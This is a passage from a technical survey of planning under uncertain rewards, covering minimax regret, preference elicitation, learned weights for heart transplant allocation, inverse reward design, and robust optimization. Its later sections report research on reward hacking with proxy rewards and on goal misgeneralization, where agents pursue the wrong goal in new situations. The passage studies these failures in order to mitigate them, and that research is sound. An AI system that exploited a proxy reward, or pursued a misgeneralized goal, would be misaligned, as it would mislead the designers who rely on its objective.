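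To include this advice, the program needs a variable for V_min and one more switch per state to identify the worst state. One of the constraints in the 2018 paper multiplies a switch by an unknown value, so it isn't linear as printed. It can be made linear in the usual way, with a large constant K: V_min ≥ V(s) − K·(1 − m(s)), where m(s) is the switch for state s.

### Regret for the planner and loss for the user

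The advice in Benavent and Zanuttini's experiments came from a simulated user who knew the true reward. In some runs, this user saw the planner's first policy and gave all the advice about it at once. In others, the user gave one piece of advice per round for ten rounds, seeing the revised policy after each. Benavent and Zanuttini chose the state for each piece of advice using the two question-selection rules from 2009.

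They ran 50 simulations on random problems with 20 to 50 states. For two thirds of the states, the planner had only the bounds −1,000 and 1,000 on the reward. They measured the planner's maximum regret over its candidate set and the actual loss under the user's reward.

Bound queries were good at lowering the planner's maximum regret, while advice quickly reduced the user's actual loss. The two measures can diverge because bound queries narrow the set of possible rewards, whereas advice describes the best policy for one user. This makes it harder to know when to stop, because the planner can compute its maximum regret but not the actual loss, so the user has to judge when the policy is good enough.

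The planner's maximum regret was higher with advice than with no information. This is puzzling because removing candidates can't raise the minimax regret, and Benavent and Zanuttini define their measure over the candidates that remain after the advice. They don't explain the increase, but it could have occurred if some of the computations used a different candidate set or starting distribution.

Giving fewer than ten pieces of advice, one at a time, led to a lower loss than giving all the optimal actions at once, which took 8 to 24 pieces (17 on average). Naming the hoped-for outcomes helped much more than naming only the actions when the user gave all the advice at once, but the two kinds of advice did about equally well when given one piece at a time.

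The results depended on the structure of the problem. Benavent and Zanuttini also ran ten simulations on grids of 5 × 5 to 7 × 7 squares, with 10 to 15 unknown rewards. Step-by-step advice had an even larger advantage there, partly because the first policy was close to a good one, so the user had to correct only eight things on average. Naming the outcome added nothing because the intended square was nearly always the most likely one.

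In a diamond-shaped problem, every shortest route to the goal passed through one state with an unknown reward. Step-by-step advice did badly because the selection rules rarely chose a state away from the robot's current route. Giving all the advice at once, along with the hoped-for outcomes, did very well because it revealed which side of the diamond the user was aiming for.

The selection rules use the width of the reward intervals, which a real user wouldn't know, so the planner would have to pick the state and ask what the user would do there. The experiments also don't test whether people find any of this advice natural to give.

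### Comparing collections of rewards

Trade-off questions, which compare two fixed collections of rewards, always leave a polytope. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* makes three changes to a planner that asks such a question whenever it can't rank two actions:

1. It waits until it has considered all the actions in every state, because a third action may turn out to beat both.
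2. It starts with the question that splits the candidate polytope most evenly, judged by 5,000 random points.
3. In early rounds, it ignores small possible advantages of one action over another, and gradually reduces this tolerance to zero.

The table gives the average number of questions over 20 runs as each change is added:

| Problem | Original | Waiting | Ordering | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
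| Two servers sharing resources | 188.65 | 108.9 | 86.9 | 66.3 |
| Helping a person with dementia | 169.85 | 114.7 | 77.85 | 71.2 |

The server problem has 90 states and 10 actions, the same as Regan and Boutilier's, where about 200 bound queries brought the regret almost to zero. This planner needed fewer queries partly because it was given the order of the rewards at the start.

Amin and Singh obtain similar information from behaviour. They put the user in an environment where one action stays in a state and the other leads at random to either the best or the worst state. The user is then choosing in a standard gamble, and a binary search over the odds finds the state's reward. One environment can test all the states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the allowed error. The method requires complete control over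 the transitions, which an experimenter rarely has.

*Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (2023) considers comparisons between whole policies, each described by its expected totals on several objectives. It assumes that the user has a hidden weight for each objective and can always do nothing, which is worth 0 on all of them. The option of doing nothing helps to fix the scale, because if a user finds policy A exactly as good as a coin toss between policy B and doing nothing, then A is worth half as much as B.

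### Designing a reward from objectives

Such questions require that someone has already chosen the objectives. In August 2026, Shi and Knox described a procedure that starts with an ordinary-language description of the task and ends with a polytope of feature weights.

The designer first lists what the task should achieve and keeps asking why each item matters. For example, a driver wants to avoid traffic and road works to save time, which the designer can measure as trip duration. For a goal that is hard to measure, such as avoiding collisions, the designer looks for a measurable substitute, such as peak acceleration.

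This usually produces more variables than the reward needs, so the next step selects the set with the lowest total measurement cost that covers them all. A variable is covered if the designer measures it, or if it has causes in the diagram and all its direct causes are covered. Suppose speed and road surface determine passenger comfort, and speed determines fuel use. Measuring comfort costs 10, fuel use 3, speed 1 and road surface 2. Measuring comfort and fuel use directly would cost 13, but measuring speed and road surface covers both for 3. Shi and Knox turn this selection into a minimum cut problem on a network, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time.

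The definition of coverage doesn't guarantee that a weighted sum of the causes can reproduce the effect. For example, comfort may drop sharply only above a certain speed. Better suspension would also change how speed affects comfort, so weights fitted to speed and road surface in one car could be wrong for a car with better suspension, even if the passenger's preferences were the same.

The last step fits the weights by asking the user which of two trajectories they prefer. Each question should cut the polytope near its middle. One choice of middle is the analytic centre, the point that maximises the sum of the logarithms of the slacks, where an inequality's slack is how far the point is from violating it. Shi and Knox also describe the volumetric centre, which is harder to define, but cutting there removes more volume per question.

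For the traveller who weighs minutes saved (w₁) against dollars saved (w₂), with both weights between 0 and 1, the analytic centre is (0.5, 0.5). The boundary through this point and the origin is w₁ = w₂, so the planner asks whether the traveller would pay a dollar to save a minute. If the answer is no, the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) remains. Once the bounds that no longer matter are dropped, its analytic centre is (1/3, 2/3), so the planner next asks whether the traveller would pay a dollar to save two minutes, which again splits the area in half.

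The planner constructs the trajectories, so any such question is possible, and the numbers can be round and easy to read. As with bound queries, the answers never contradict one another, so a mistaken answer goes unnoticed.

Shi and Knox state that the number of questions grows as n·log κ, where κ = nR/ε for n weights, an initial box of size R and a tolerance ε. With six weights, R = 1 and ε = 0.05, n·log κ is about 29, and the number of questions is that times a constant. They report no experiments, so the size of the constant is unknown, as is how well people answer questions about made-up trajectories.

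The bound comes from general methods that shrink a region's volume, and a small volume doesn't guarantee accurate weights. The possible values of three weights that add up to 1 form a triangle, and the answers might reduce it to a long sliver. The sliver has almost no area, but the weights at its two ends can be very different.

### Learning the weights for heart transplants

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) also use the analytic centre, but note that it gives no advance limit on the number of questions needed to estimate the weights to a given accuracy. They therefore add a second phase that has such a limit.

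Earlier studies of organ allocation often asked people which of two patients should receive an organ. Zilberstein and colleagues object that this asks about the means instead of the ends. They ask people to compare two results for the whole system, each described by six measures, and use an optimisation program to find the rules that achieve the best results. In one example, the second option saves 692 more lives a year on the waiting list but gives 55 fewer transplants to socio-economically disadvantaged patients. Participants can also answer that the options are too close to call.

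If x lists a policy's six results, scaled so that more is always better, its value is w·x. This is the same form as an IRMDP with feature weights. A preference for x over y adds the inequality

w·(x − y) ≥ −δ.

Zilberstein and colleagues set δ to 0.01, so that a wrong answer to a very close question doesn't exclude the true weights.

The goal is to learn each person's weights rather than to find one policy with low regret. A low maximum regret is a guarantee only for the policies available at the time, which change with the supply of donors and with medical practice. It also doesn't provide weights to average across people.

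The two aims coincide if the regret covers every possible direction of preference. Let u be the true weights and û the estimate, both scaled to length 1. Among all profiles x of length 1, the one with the highest value u·x is u itself, with value 1. The regret of choosing û is therefore

1 − û·u = ½ · ‖û − u‖².

To estimate the weights to within 0.05, the planner would have to reduce this maximum regret to 0.00125.

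The second phase uses the same fact: whoever finds the user's favourite profile of length 1 has found the weights. It starts with a fine grid of such profiles, which has millions of points for six measures. The questions from the first phase already rule out many of them. Each round then has three steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the remaining profiles.
2. Ask the user enough pairwise questions to rank the sample.
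3. Discard every profile that can't beat the favourite in the sample under any weights consistent with the answers.

The last step is the dominance test from decision analysis and needs no more questions. On average, such a round discards at least half of the grid. If all the answers are correct, the final weights are within ε of the true ones, and the expected number of questions for d measures grows roughly as d²·log²(1/ε). In the worst case, any method needs at least on the order of d·log(1/ε) questions. Zilberstein and colleagues also prove that without assuming linear utility, finding the best compromise between just two people can take exponentially many questions.

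In simulations with six measures, the combined method needed fewer questions than either phase alone or a minimax regret method. A recent binary search method needed about as few, but when the answers contained noise, the combined method's error was 30% lower.

### What 26 participants wanted

Zilberstein and colleagues recruited participants from academic communities. Of the 48 people who started, 26 finished, after 39.8 questions on average and 74 at most. The other 22 stopped after an average of 8.3 questions. More than half of those who finished had a doctorate, so their weights may not represent those of patients, donors' families or the wider public.

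Each participant then answered ten more random questions. The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of the answers exactly, or 80.0% excluding answers that were too close to call. The figure rises to 91.2% if predictions that favour the wrong option by no more than 0.1 also count as correct. The algorithm was set to find the weights to within 0.05, but about one in four new answers still disagreed with them. Some people probably answered inconsistently, and some may have preferences that no weighted sum can express.

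To test for nonlinear preferences, Zilberstein and colleagues had three language models predict the new answers of the 13 participants who had written explanations, using those explanations and the participants' earlier answers. The best model got 79.2% right, compared with 82.3% for the fitted weights, a difference of four answers out of 130. This result gives no reason to replace the linear model, but the test was too small to rule out nonlinear preferences.

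Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the participants' weights and trained a neural network to allocate hearts accordingly. It learned from the best possible allocation for January to March 2019, calculated in hindsight. They then simulated April to December 2019 and compared the trained policy with the current US rules and with a greedy policy that always picks the patient who is predicted to gain the most life years:

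| Measure | Average weight | Current rules | Greedy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within one year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, socio-economically disadvantaged | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, biologically hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
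| Miles travelled per donor heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Share of the best value possible in hindsight | – | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The trained policy does better than the current rules on everything except distance. About nine tenths of its gain in value comes from life years. Statistical models estimate these life years, and both new policies use such estimates to choose patients, so the simulation may exaggerate their lead over the current rules.

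The greedy policy has an overall score of 0.92 without using anyone's weights. Learning the weights adds only 0.03 to that score but raises the transplant rate for socio-economically disadvantaged patients from 60.8% to 66.2%.

Averaging the weights maximises the participants' average utility if everyone's weights are on a common scale, but it can hide disagreement. The weight for patients who are hard to match averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so a few participants must have cared about it far more than the rest. Zilberstein and colleagues mention rules that take fairness into account as an alternative. A planner could also treat the 26 weight vectors as a candidate set and choose the policy that minimises the largest regret among the participants.

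## A set of rewards compared with one specified reward: 2017 to 2026

A designer who is unsure about the lawn's reward could specify a single best guess, such as 5, instead of a candidate set. The set is useful only if it makes the robot behave differently than it would with the guess. Whether it does depends on the criterion for choosing a policy and on whether the planner can still learn something.

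### When the average reward is enough

Suppose the planner has a prior, which assigns a probability p(r) to each candidate reward function, and wants the highest expected value. Suppose also that nothing the robot will see or hear depends on which candidate is true. It then has to use the same policy, with the same occupancy frequency f, under all of them. The expected value of that policy is

Σ p(r) · (r·f) = (Σ p(r) · r)·f = r̄·f,

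where the sums run over the candidates and r̄ is the mean reward. As with Lazzati and Metelli's average over the remaining rewards, the best policy for the prior is therefore the best policy for r̄, and the planner can discard everything else in the prior. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, point out the awkward consequence: a robot that maximises expected reward ignores the uncertainty that its designers worked so hard to represent.

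When a planner uses only the mean reward, a constraint linking two rewards affects its choice only by changing the mean. For example, if the lawn and the orchard are together worth at least 10, and all pairs of rewards between 0 and 10 that meet this constraint are equally likely, the mean is 6⅔ for each area. The planner is then indifferent between the lawn, the orchard and any mixture of the two. A maximin planner chooses between them with an even coin toss, because only that guarantees an expected reward of at least 5.

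Minimax regret can also select a randomized policy that no single reward would make uniquely optimal. In the original garden, where the yard is worth 4 and the lawn's reward ℓ lies between 0 and 10, the robot minimizes its maximum regret by going to the lawn with probability 0.6. For any known ℓ, going to one of the areas for certain is at least as good. A designer can make any deterministic policy optimal by giving its actions a reward of 1 and all other actions 0, but finding out which policy to reward requires first solving the problem over the whole set.

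### A reason to ask and a limit on the loss

The proof fails once the planner can learn something, because the policy can then differ between candidates. The following three states of knowledge have the same mean reward for the lawn, and lead to the same choice if the planner can't ask anything:

| What the planner knows about the lawn | Choice without asking | Expected value | Gain from first asking whether it is worth at least 4 |
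|---|---|---|---|
| It is worth exactly 5 | Lawn | 5 | 0 |
| All values from 0 to 10 are equally likely | Lawn | 5 | 0.8 |
| It is worth 0 or 10, with equal probability | Lawn | 5 | 2 |

In the second row, the answer is yes with probability 0.6, in which case the lawn is worth 7 on average. If the answer is no, the robot goes to the yard, which is worth 4, so the expected value is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.8. A planner with the single reward 5 computes a gain of 0 for every question, so it has no reason to ask any.

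Observation has the same effect. Suppose the robot can see the lawn's reward when it gets there, and a path leads from the lawn to the yard. With γ = 0.5, it collects 0.5ℓ in its first step on the lawn and 0.5 times the larger of ℓ and 4 afterwards. In the second row, the average is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 5.8 = 5.4.

A single reward also gives no limit on the possible loss. Going to the lawn loses nothing if the reward is 5, but it can lose 4 if the reward is elsewhere in the interval.

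Regret doesn't always measure the loss people worry about. If the lawn is worth 10, a robot in the yard has a value of 4 and a regret of 6. If the lawn could be worth −2, a robot on the lawn would also have a regret of 6, but the user would have been better off leaving it in the shed. For this reason, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to theories that measure performance only against the optimum. They instead compare performance with two other values. The baseline value is the value if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is that of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences, and it is typically far lower. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline, but it loses only a small part of the difference between the baseline and orthogonal values, so its performance isn't catastrophic.

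Marklund and colleagues average over a prior, but the baseline can also be used with a set of candidate rewards. If f₀ is the occupancy frequency of doing nothing, then r·(f − f₀) is linear in r, so one linear program finds its minimum over a polytope of rewards. A designer can require this minimum to be at least 0 and then minimise regret among the policies that meet this requirement.

### The written reward as evidence

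Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a robot should treat the reward its designer wrote, called the proxy, as evidence about the true reward. Their work is now mainly of historical interest as a source of the idea, since they tested it only in small simulated grids. The rewards are weighted sums of features, and the inference goes as follows:

1. The designer writes proxy weights w̃ with a particular training environment in mind.
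2. The robot plans with w̃ in that environment and computes the expected feature totals φ̃ of the resulting behaviour.
3. For each possible vector of true weights w, the robot computes how likely the designer was to write w̃. The model is P(w̃ | w) = exp(β·(w·φ̃)) / Z(w), so proxies that lead to good behaviour in training are more likely. The number β says how reliable the designer is, and Z(w) adds up the same expression over all the proxies the designer could have written.
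4. Multiplying by a prior over w and rescaling gives the posterior, the robot's updated beliefs about the true weights.

Suppose the training garden has no pond. The total for the feature "in the pond" is then 0 whatever proxy reward the designer writes, so the pond's weight multiplies 0 in the numerator and in every term of Z(w). The likelihood therefore doesn't depend on that weight, and the robot stays as uncertain about ponds as it was in the prior, even if the proxy gives them a reward of 0.

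Computing Z(w) is hard because each of its terms requires solving a planning problem. One approximation uses a random sample of proxies. Another replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories, which amounts to treating the proxy as β demonstrations with feature totals φ̃.

The robot draws a sample of weight vectors from the posterior and plans for the worst one. The worst case over a finite sample is also the worst case over the smallest polytope that contains it, so this is maximin planning in an IRMDP. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim as choosing actions whose rewards vary little across the sampled weights. In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results when they took the worst case separately at each step, which is the same as planning with lower bounds. The sample then needs only one pessimistic vector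 for each type of terrain, instead of a single vector that is pessimistic about all of them.

Their test environment, Lavaland, is a grid of dirt, grass and target squares. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. In the test map, 5% of the squares were lava, which the designer had never considered. In a second version, two sensors gave matching readings for every square during training, but during testing, lava registered as grass on one and as a target on the other. A robot that took the proxy literally often drove onto the lava, while the robot that inferred the true reward mostly avoided it in both versions. It also avoided lava when it had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements per square. All methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

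The robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including good things such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the main remedy to be asking the designer follow-up questions.

### Rewards that correlate with a proxy

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, from April 2026, defines its candidate set by correlation with a proxy reward instead of by inequalities. Given a reference policy, the set contains every reward function that has a fixed mean, a fixed standard deviation and a fixed correlation ρ with the proxy over the states and actions that policy visits. The planner then looks for the maximin policy.

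Suppose the reference policy splits its time equally between the yard, the lawn and the orchard (ignoring the shed), and the proxy rewards for them are 5, 10 and 0. Exactly two reward functions then have the same mean and spread as the proxy and a correlation of ρ = 0.5 with it. One swaps the proxy's rewards for the yard and the lawn, and the other swaps those for the yard and the orchard.

| Policy | Value under the proxy | Yard and lawn exchanged | Yard and orchard exchanged |
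|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always the lawn | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Lawn ⅔, yard ⅓ | 8.33 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

The proxy favours the lawn, but always going there is not guaranteed to improve on the reference policy. The mixed policy, which only moves the orchard's share of time to the lawn, guarantees an improvement of 6.67. Always going to the lawn is the best choice only if ρ is above about 0.87.

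In general, rescale the proxy so that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Let m be the new policy's average proxy reward, and let χ² measure how much it changes the visits, as the average squared relative change. The guaranteed improvement over the reference policy is

ρ·m − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − m²),

in standard deviations of the true reward. To see why, split the change in visits into a part proportional to the proxy, which has size m, and a remainder of size √(χ² − m²). The correlation fixes how much the true reward gains from the first part. An adversary can turn everything else in the true reward against the remainder. If the new policy goes somewhere the reference policy never goes, nothing limits the possible loss.

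Fixing the standard deviation makes the set non-convex, so it isn't a polytope. In the garden example, the average of the two candidate rewards has too small a standard deviation to belong to the set. This non-convexity doesn't matter for maximin, because adding averages of candidates to the set never lowers a policy's worst value. A linear version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with non-negative weights. The conditions on the mean and the correlation are then linear in the weights, while the condition on the standard deviation is quadratic.

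The experiments covered traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a tomato-watering game and the fine-tuning of a language model, with five training runs per method. The comparison method, ORPO, maximises the proxy but penalises departures from the reference policy. In the table, 0 is the performance of the reference policy, and ρ is 0.3 for traffic and 0.7 for the pandemic:

| Measure | ORPO | Max-min | Linear max-min |
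|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, true reward | 16.9 | 12.7 | 16.5 |
| Traffic, worst reward in the full set | −19,600 | −268 | −11,900 |
| Traffic, worst weights on the proxy's features | −0.69 | −0.06 | 0.20 |
| Pandemic, true reward | −1.04 | 1.25 | 3.65 |
| Pandemic, worst reward in the full set | −5,310,000 | −63 | −682,000 |
| Pandemic, worst weights on the proxy's features | −2.41 | −1.11 | 0.65 |

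Max-min had by far the best worst case over the full set, but its score of −268 was still below the 0 guaranteed by keeping the reference policy. That guarantee means an exact solution can't score below 0, so the training must have stopped far from one. Max-min's worst-case score was also negative in the other three environments. Only the linear version guaranteed an improvement, and only if the true reward is a weighted sum of the proxy's features. For the language model, max-min improved the worst case from −1.84 to −0.10, but its true reward was 5.4, compared with 8.3 for ORPO.

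### Regret over situations instead of rewards

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues assume that the true reward is known and apply minimax regret to the situations an agent may face. A simulated mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. It may learn to go to the corner instead, and then ignore cheese elsewhere. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

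Suppose all values lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in a share α of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most α on average. If α is at most ε and training stops once the average loss is at most ε, training can end with this mouse. Minimax regret rules it out, because an adversary would pick only mazes where the cheese is away from the corner. The mouse can see which maze it is in, so some policy is optimal in every maze and has a maximum regret of 0. A policy with a maximum regret of at most ε loses at most ε in every maze, and therefore at most ε on average over any mixture of mazes. In an IRMDP the planner can't see which reward is true, so the smallest maximum regret is usually above 0.

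The set here consists of probability distributions over mazes. Regret is linear in those probabilities, but the experiments trained neural networks instead of solving linear programs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training on random mazes with methods that keep replaying the mazes where estimated regret is highest. They used three grid worlds and varied α from 0.001% to 10%. Agents trained the ordinary way pursued the wrong goal in two of the worlds until α reached about 10%, and in the third until it reached about 1%. Agents trained with the most flexible regret-based method, which was given the exact best value for every maze, learned the right goal in all three worlds at every positive α.

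When the same method estimated the best value from the mouse's own past results, it did worse than ordinary training in the hardest world, where the mouse has to collect keys and open chests. If the mouse has never done well in a maze, its past results don't show how well it could have done, so its estimated regret is small. The results also depend on having a correct reward in the rare mazes, where designers are most likely to make mistakes.

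### Repairing a single reward

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) provides the strongest practical case against keeping a set of rewards. Its method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), works with one reward at a time, adding a correction computed by a neural network to the designer's proxy. Each round, PBRR trains a policy on the corrected reward, collects preferences between trajectories from this policy and trajectories from a reference policy, and updates the correction.

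Suppose the proxy gives the lawn a reward of 10 and the yard 4, the robot drives to the lawn, and the user prefers a trajectory that ends in the yard. The corrections that fit this answer form a half-space, in which the lawn's reward is below the yard's. To choose among them, PBRR favours lowering the reward of the rejected trajectory over raising that of the preferred one. It also avoids changing rewards along trajectories that the proxy already ranked correctly. Both rules suit proxies that reward bad behaviour too highly, and their influence fades over the rounds.

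Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato problems, with three training runs in the main experiment and nine in a check of statistical significance. After two updates, PBRR did better than all the other methods in three environments and matched the best one in traffic. In the nine-run check, it significantly beat every other method in at least one round in those three environments, and no other method significantly beat it after the first round of questions. PBRR worked about as well with a random reference policy as with a sensible one. It did not work as well when a random neural network replaced the proxy, so the method needs a proxy that is at least somewhat informative.

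These results show that a single reward can be good enough if someone keeps correcting it. PBRR asks for feedback by a fixed rule, comparing the current policy with the reference policy every round. It doesn't quantify the remaining loss, so the user has to judge when to stop. A variant that tracks all the policies that could still be optimal has a proven regret bound, but the proof assumes that a trajectory's value is linear in known features, and the experiments with neural networks drop that assumption.

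### When the true reward is outside the set

Every guarantee from a candidate set holds only if the set contains the true reward, and one wrong answer to a bound query can exclude it. If the lawn is worth 1 but the user says that it is worth at least 5, the planner calculates a regret of 0 and the robot loses 3. Asking more questions about the midpoint doesn't correct the error, even if the user answers them correctly. The interval shrinks from [5, 10] to [5, 7.5], [5, 6.25] and so on toward 5, and never reaches 4.

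A mistaken demonstration can do as much harm. If the lawn is worth 10 and a distracted user takes the robot to the yard, the planner infers that ℓ is at most 4. It calculates a regret of 0 for the yard, and the robot loses 6.

How much the guarantee suffers depends on how far outside the set the true reward is. Let r be the true reward, r′ a candidate that differs from it by at most η in every entry, and δ the calculated maximum regret of the policy f. For any other policy g,

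r·g − r·f = r′·(g − f) + (r − r′)·(g − f) ≤ δ + 2η/(1 − γ),

because the frequencies of each policy total 1/(1 − γ). In the garden only the lawn's reward is wrong, by 4, and no two policies differ by more than one discounted visit to the lawn. The loss can therefore be at most 0 + 4. A small error does only limited damage, but the planner doesn't know η.

A missing feature puts the true reward outside the set even if every answer is correct. The 2026 paper on correlated proxies tested this by recalculating the worst case with the features of the true reward. In traffic, these include commuting time, while the proxy measures average speed. In the pandemic, they include the political cost of lockdowns. The linear version's guarantee fell from 0.20 to −0.12 in traffic and from 0.65 to −0.17 in the pandemic, while the general version stayed at −0.06 and −1.11. The linear version lost its guaranteed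 improvement because it assumed the wrong features, but its worst case in the pandemic was still better than the general version's.

Putting a probability distribution over rewards doesn't solve this problem on its own. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires only a prior over true rewards and a practical way to update it, but no update can assign probability to a reward that the prior excludes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing terrain by its colour values. Probably no weighted sum of red, green and blue comes close to what the designer wants.

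### Wider sets, soft constraints and probabilities

The simplest protection against wrong answers is a margin. If the planner treats "at least 5" as "at least 3", the interval is [3, 10], the robot goes to the lawn with probability 6/7, and the maximum regret is 0.86. This interval still excludes a lawn worth 1. A margin of 4 would include it, but the maximum regret over [1, 10] is 2, only slightly better than the 2.4 before the planner asked the question.

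The planner can instead keep every reward that contradicts at most one answer. A single answer then excludes no rewards, so the user has to confirm each bound before it takes effect, which doubles the number of questions. The set of remaining rewards is a union of polytopes, one for each answer that might be wrong, and usually isn't convex.

The traffic experiment shows how much a badly chosen width can hurt performance. A lower ρ allows the true reward to differ more from the proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* reports results for nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. On the original scale, the reference policy had a true reward of −1,004. Max-min improved on this only at ρ = 0.3 and 0.4, scoring −750 and −733. It scored −1,428 at 0.1 and −1,337 at 0.9. Some of this may come from poor training, because the policy trained for 0.3 had a better worst case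 at ρ = 0.9 than the policy trained for 0.9. The paper suggests estimating ρ from a sample of true rewards, which requires someone who can supply them.

A soft constraint lets the adversary violate an answer but reduces its score for doing so. Suppose each unit of violation of "at least 5" reduces the score by 0.5, while the bounds 0 and 10 stay strict. If the robot goes to the lawn with probability x, the adversary can score 4x − 2.5 at ℓ = 0 or 6(1 − x) at ℓ = 10. Both scores are 0.9 at x = 0.85, so with that choice the robot's loss is at most 0.9 plus half the amount by which the true reward violates the answer. If the lawn is worth 1, the violation is 4, so the limit is 2.9, and the actual loss is 2.55.

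This guarantee holds even if the answer is wrong, but it makes the robot do worse when the answer is right, because the robot still goes to the yard 15% of the time. The result also depends on the penalty for violating the constraint. The robot ignores the answer if the penalty is 0, and always goes to the lawn, as if the constraint were strict, if the penalty is 1 or more.

If the planner knows how often the user is wrong, it can use probabilities, so that an answer never permanently rules out the true reward. Suppose all values from 0 to 10 are equally likely at first and the user answers correctly 90% of the time. After "at least 5", the lawn's mean reward is 0.9 × 7.5 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 7. The robot goes there with an expected loss of 0.16, compared with 0 under the strict constraint. If the user then answers no to the same question, the two answers cancel out and the mean returns to 5.

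An expected loss doesn't limit the actual loss, which can still be 4. As a compromise, the planner can keep an interval, [2.5, 10] after the first answer, that contains the true reward with 95% probability. Using minimax regret over this interval, the planner sends the robot to the lawn with probability 0.8. This limits the expected loss to 1.2, unless the true reward is outside the interval.

More noise also makes learning from preferences less effective. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues varied the noise in their simulated user's judgments in the tomato game. A slight increase made no difference to PBRR, but performance fell when they doubled the noise, which lowered the share of pairs the user judged correctly from 90% to 75%.

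Mistakes are independent in both the calculation above and that test. A user who misunderstands the question as being about a long stay on the lawn instead of a single step will give the same wrong answer every time. After ten such answers, the odds that the lawn is worth at least 5 are more than three billion to one under a model with a 10% error rate.
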